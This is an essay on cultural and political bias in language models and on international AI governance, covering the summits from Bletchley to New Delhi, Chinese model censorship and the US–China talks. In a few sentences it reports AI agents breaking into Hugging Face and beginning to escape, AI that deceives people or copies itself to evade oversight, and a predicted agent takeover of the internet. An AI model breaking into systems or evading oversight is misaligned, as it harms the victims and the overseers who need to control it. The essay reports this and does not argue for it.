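In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested models on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions taken from the World Values Survey and Pew polls. They found that the models' answers leaned towards Western opinion, and that asking a model to answer for a particular country could produce stereotypes. The models they tested are now several generations old.

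### The same lean in newer and Chinese models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten American and ten Chinese models to two questionnaires about morality with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the questions from the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30 on average, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones.

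Much of the difference comes from a few topics. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On the other questionnaire, the models and the Americans put more weight than the Chinese participants on avoiding harm to others. AI companies train their models to be harmless, which may unintentionally make the models sound more American. Chinese developers also train on internet text, about half of which is English, and OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

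In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map test on 12 models, most of them small. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese companies, fell in the self-expression half.

The newest models contain a good deal of information about other countries' values, but they need a prompt to use it. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how adults would answer the ten questions. When the prompt named no country, the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the real positions of 40 countries. (These units differ from those of Tao and colleagues.) The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of this map, so an estimate at the centre would have been more accurate.

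Naming the country reduced the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were still among the five places with the largest errors. Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, and Qwen, the only Chinese model, overshot the most. The models' portrayal of each country was on average about five to seven years out of date.

### How much survives a change of wording

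A person who opposes abortion will usually still oppose it if a pollster reverses the order of the answers, but AI models are less consistent. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

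The results also depend on which answers the model can choose from. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced GPT-4o to choose between countries. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

Tone has a similar effect. When Nguyen and Ahmad phrased their instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative way, Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. For 42% of model-question pairs, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the typical difference between models.

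These results make it unwise to claim that GPT-4o has Finnish values, or to rank two models that are close together. They cast less doubt on the finding of a general Western lean, because Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise with the differences between models, and the models share the lean. Even Mistral-7B started so far towards self-expression that a shift of 2.4 units the other way would have left it in the self-expression half of the map. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values. Haslett and colleagues found a similar lean with a second questionnaire, after asking each model every question 20 times.

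"Western values" is still too broad a label. Khan and colleagues found that one or two cultural dimensions barely helped predict how countries would group on all six, for both people and models. A model that gives typically Dutch answers about sexuality may not do so about authority or immigration. None of the ten map questions is about AI, so the map does not show whether a chatbot would pass on Western ideas about AI's dangers.

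Refusals are also a problem for these tests. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B did not answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that best separate countries. Khan and colleagues want researchers to choose their methods in advance and look for conditions under which their own results fail, but they do not consider such tests fundamentally invalid.

### Indian writers with an American autocomplete

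Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) avoids this problem with a writing experiment. In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited online each wrote three short English essays, about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

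GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Indians nevertheless used its suggestions more than Americans did. About 53% of the text in Indians' essays came from the AI, compared with 42% for Americans.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program identified the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
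| How often it did so from the email alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The email result is striking because always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time in the group with AI. Emails about leave rarely mention festivals or foods, so the suggestions must have changed more than the choice of topic. The AI did not significantly reduce Indians' grammatical errors, so better grammar does not explain the change. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who used AI wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

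The AI also made Americans' texts more like one another, so part of the effect is a general loss of variety. To find the direction of influence, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had AI with people from the other country who did not. The AI's suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans towards Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

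The experiment is good evidence that one AI model moved some Indians' writing towards an American style for an hour or less. It did not test whether the participants' values changed, or whether they wrote differently afterwards. Newer models might make better suggestions if they were told the writer was Indian. But people can't usually give instructions to the autocomplete in an email program, so they may not get the improvement that Daryani and colleagues found from naming a country.

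### Political limits in Chinese models

Officials in Europe and the United States worry that cheap Chinese models will spread the Communist Party's views. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers the socialist system or harms the country's image.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

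The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology alone does not explain it. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that they did not prove regulation caused the refusals, but it is the most likely explanation.

Foreign users may see fewer Chinese Communist Party talking points from Chinese models. In late 2025, the *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US standards agency NIST, found that the Chinese model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. However, Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than whether the model was Chinese.

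Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models, for subtler guidance, such as flattering accounts of China's reputation. They found some in models from every company. Companies often do not have to disclose which model a product is built on, so people may use a Chinese model without knowing it. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

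The evaluators are not neutral. Sweden's psychological defence agency paid for Colville and colleagues' report. The US commerce secretary used NIST's announcement of an earlier DeepSeek test to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But Pan and Xu's academic study supports the main finding, so accepting that finding does not depend on trusting these governments.

Chinese models can be politically cautious and still give American-sounding answers about morality. For example, a model may refuse to discuss Liu Xiaobo but give a liberal answer about casual sex. Chinese regulators seem to have influenced models' answers about the Party more than the other values the models express.

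### Local languages and locally built models

An obvious remedy is to ask in the local language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 questions in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. It also tested three prompts that named the country. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced the gap between a model's answers and those of real people, calculated from the paper's results. A minus sign means the gap grew.

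| Model | Local language only | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Language alone barely helped, and it made Qwen worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but most of the gap remained. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult. Haslett and colleagues likewise found that Chinese prompts and a Chinese identity reduced the American lean only slightly. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), however, reported that a matching language usually helped, with some exceptions.

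In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that commercial American models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. They found text from Chinese state media in at least 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used training dataset, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. When they trained a small model further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

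A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly within its borders. Models described governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that switching to a local language to escape Western bias may bring answers closer to the local government's opinions without bringing them much closer to the public's.

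The Chinese results show that building a model locally does not guarantee a better match either. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride, though they tested it only in English. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused a large share of questions about political figures when asked in Russian, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). These tests did not cover Latam-GPT or SEA-LION, which could inherit some tendencies of the foreign models they were adapted from.

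Whether a model should match a country's average opinion is also debatable. A chatbot that gave the typical Jordanian answer about homosexuality would agree with most Jordanians and might hurt a gay teenager in Amman. Matching survey averages also doesn't settle the question of control that Te Hiku raised. A foreign company could build a model that matches Māori opinion perfectly and still decide, without asking any Māori, what the model will say next year.

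## How different framings affect international talks

Governments that disagree about the main danger of AI have signed joint statements on the subject. They held four global AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and the title changed from "safety" at the first to "impact" at the last. The summit declarations are useful evidence because many of the same countries endorsed several of them. But the host government steers the drafting, so a declaration shows what the host cared about and what its guests would tolerate, which may differ from what they most feared.

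### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main concerns in the text | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, through misuse or loss of control | 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Kenya, and the EU | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with weapons, and AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
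| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, effects on work and the environment | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access to AI and its benefits | 89 countries and two international organisations | No leading AI power |

Even the countries that signed at Bletchley differed in what they stressed. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister who attended, said all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. China then declined to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, without giving a clear public reason.

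The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for almost opposite reasons. The American government apparently feared too much international control. Its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government wanted the text to say more, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

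A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia and France (The Week, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the text as nonbinding, and Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* notes that it respects national sovereignty. Endorsing it therefore committed governments to very little. Nine days before India announced the list of endorsers, the United States had voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. At the summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

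News reports give different totals for endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration on AI. India first announced 88, which its IT minister said comprised 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) has 81 in its headline but 88 in its text, and lists the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development among the endorsers. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, still used this figure in late March.

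### Why "safety" became "impact"

Critics fairly called both the Bletchley and Paris summits missed opportunities, but for opposite reasons. Bletchley's critics said it neglected AI's present harms, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought Paris neglected the dangers of very powerful AI.

The change brought more countries into the discussion. Only three African countries signed at Bletchley, and governments still trying to get reliable electricity to their clinics had little to say there about models that might copy themselves. New Delhi's seven areas for action included access to AI resources, training, and AI for science and social empowerment. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as built on the idea that everyone should share in AI's benefits. According to Fortune, many people had also hoped the summit would help middle powers influence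 an industry dominated by a few American and Chinese companies, and some of them left with mixed feelings.

The drawback is clearest in what companies promised. In Seoul, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within them. In New Delhi, companies promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both promises are worthwhile, particularly for speakers of Zulu or Bhojpuri, but neither would stop a dangerous model. One of the declaration's seven headings is "secure and trusted AI", but none mentions loss of control, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

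The evidence does not show that poorer countries pushed catastrophe off the agenda. The title of the Seoul leaders' declaration had combined safety, innovation and inclusion, so one text can cover all three. Between Seoul and Paris, American voters elected a president who disliked AI regulation, and France, the host in Paris, wanted investment. Work on extreme risks also continued outside the declarations, in the *International AI Safety Report* and in a network of government testing institutes, though that network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025.

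### What the UN and Shanghai offer poorer countries

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with the scientific panel. It planned the first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, including the many that no summit host had invited. The dialogue covers only civilian AI and cannot impose rules. Its subjects include safety, human rights and the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries.

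For a country such as Malawi, the UN route offers a voice and free scientific advice, but not yet much computing power. At the New Delhi summit the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The sum is small by the industry's standards, but it still has to be raised, and the United States, the richest member state, has opposed even the panel. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

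China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders, who signed in Shanghai on 16 July, included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) calls the agreement a treaty. Joining a treaty is a bigger step than endorsing a summit text, which may be one reason WAICO began with about a third as many countries as the New Delhi declaration.

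Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founding agreement promises beneficial, safe and fair AI, but Xinhua's two reports mention no fund, computing centre or number of training places. China's most valuable offer at present is probably its open models, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as a way of courting the rest of the world. A hospital in Laos could download one whether or not Laos had joined WAICO. Membership would be worth more if it brought the chips and engineers needed to run the model, or a real vote on common standards.

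Guterres attended the launch, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, and said a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Countries can belong to both bodies, but a headquarters in Shanghai gives China more influence than it has in the 193-member General Assembly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide from a Washington think tank, presents the season's meetings as a sign of growing division.

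### Amodei's appeal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a long essay asking the industry to slow the development of frontier AI so that safety work could catch up. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

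*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and called for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies renting computing power in other countries.

These two requests are consistent from an American point of view. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. If they pause for six months and China does not, they lose their lead. If China lacks chips, its companies advance more slowly, so the Americans can pause without losing their lead. In Beijing, the same plan looks like a request to help a rival stay ahead.

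Chinese replies concentrated on that part. *Global Times* dismissed the essay the next day as a Cold War tactic. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was more restrained, criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but saying that all parties should work together on AI. He did not say the technology was safe. Doing so would have been awkward, because in July Xi had called for measures against loss of control.

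President Trump rejected the other half of the appeal. He played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. He said "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China.

Some other governments responded according to their position in the AI industry. Indian officials saw no reason to slow their country's work on applications, while the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, backed the idea of pacing frontier development. Europe has few frontier developers, so it would lose less from a slowdown than the United States or China would.

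BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a declaration in New Delhi on the day Amodei's essay appeared, so it was not a reply to him. This declaration is separate from the February one on AI. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) emphasises the declaration's statement that AI offers immense opportunities for growth and development. The declaration continued an established position, since a 2025 statement by BRICS leaders had already combined reducing AI's risks with respect for sovereignty and the needs of the Global South.

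Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, criticises the declaration for recognising risks but proposing no restraint on frontier development. Given the timing, BRICS can be excused for not responding to Amodei, but the criticism still partly holds because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

### Trump and Xi's talks on AI

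American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May meeting led to a council on trade, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AI became prominent in September. Officials from both sides had a "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchange on it during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the White House a few days later, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted limits,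 as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports.

They nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that some experts considered these steps important even though the summit produced no breakthrough. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

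After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he said in one sentence that the pledge covered "any military decisions" and in another that it covered only major operations. A drone strike on one lorry would fall under the first description but probably not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that more than a week later neither government had explained how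 the pledge would work. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### When the same word means different things

The official U.S. and Chinese versions of the September agreement use different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers use more narrowly. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it.

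The governments reached an agreement despite this difference. Vague wording may even have helped, because each government could describe the result in its own way at home. The same was true at Bletchley, where China could endorse "safety" as *anquan*, a word that also covers political security.

Problems are more likely when officials have to use the agreement. If an AI agent running on a server in Shenzhen hacked a hospital in Ohio, both governments would probably call it an incident. But if an American chatbot spread forbidden political material in China, Beijing might report it as an *anquan* incident, while Washington would call it free speech. "Human involvement" is similarly ambiguous, because an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, is involved in the decision.

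American and British officials read the Paris statement in English, so translation does not explain why they refused to sign it. They refused because of what it included or left out.

### Suspicion of self-interest

Amodei's essay is the best evidence that suspicion can damage a safety proposal. It made American superiority part of its argument for slowing down, and Chinese commentators used that to dismiss the rest of it.

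Washington's later actions gave them more reason to do so. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei had asked for limits on such rentals two months earlier. The Trump administration acted on a part of his appeal that would hold China back, but still opposed the part that would slow American companies. The essay may not have caused the new rules, which followed a spying scandal involving the chip company Nvidia. The administration's choice is also weak evidence of Amodei's own motives, since he had asked his company and its American competitors to slow down as well.

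Chip controls did not prevent agreement. The United States tightened them two weeks before Bletchley, and China signed anyway. It tightened them again three days before Shenzhen, and according to Bessent, Xi still agreed to the military pledge. China's government seems able to separate a dispute over chips from a general statement about safety. It objected more strongly when an American presented the chip limits as a safety measure.

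The suspicion is mutual. Bessent described Chinese models as dangerous, said people were using them in cyberattacks, and argued that an American lead was the best defence. Smaller countries can also doubt both powers. Mithun MK wants India to seek a temporary pause, but warns that American and Chinese companies could use one to preserve their lead. Mithun MK also suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to training systems and incident reports, so that other countries would not have to take a rival's word.

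### Trading access for restraint

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for such a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

Mithun MK proposes something similar for AI, combining a limited pause in frontier development with wider access to computing power and models in local languages. This would address the fear that a pause freezes the existing hierarchy. Under the nuclear treaty, the countries that gained access also accepted restraint. But most countries that want access to AI have no frontier model to slow down, so the United States and China would have to provide both the restraint and much of the access. Poorer countries could offer markets, data and political support in return.

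The summit record shows little sign of such a trade. Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the texts came to give more space to access and less to restraint, but nobody made one depend on the other. WAICO also promises wider access but, judging by its published aims, does not require members to limit their most capable models.

A more direct bargain between Washington and Beijing would trade better American chips for verified limits on dangerous systems. The two governments already discuss AI alongside trade, and their September statements listed the incident channel with tariffs and coal. Wu reports no link between these items, though, and Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition. He also said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. If so, the United States would have to offer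 something better than the H200, and its November rules make that less likely. For now this bargain is only an idea, and it does not explain what governments have done.

### Does power decide the outcome anyway?

A sceptic could say that this attention to wording is misplaced. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so no declaration can restrain frontier AI without its consent. In mid-November it and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). That agreement and the new chip rules may well affect China's AI industry more than four summit declarations have. The election of a new president also did more than any new wording to move the United States from the position agreed at Bletchley to Vance's.

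The sceptic is right about binding limits, since none of the four declarations forced a powerful country to do something it opposed. The countries that most wanted AI to be shared could not make anyone share it.

Power explains less about who signs. The United States was the leading AI power, with Trump as president, both when it refused to sign the Paris statement and when it endorsed New Delhi's. A voluntary text about opportunity was evidently easier for his government to accept. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States had just announced a trade deal with India and had a diplomatic reason to please the host. Britain's behaviour suggests that alliances matter too. It had found the Paris text too vague, but then joined the United States in endorsing New Delhi's, which was also very general.

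Framing can also affect what officials are prepared for. The Seoul statement's mention of AI that evades oversight gave governments a reason to develop tests for it, and some of their institutes did so before agents began to escape. The US–China incident channel will better test the sceptic's view. If power alone matters, each government will report only incidents that embarrass the other. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a common definition and then used the channel to disclose failures by their own companies, that would count against the sceptic's view.
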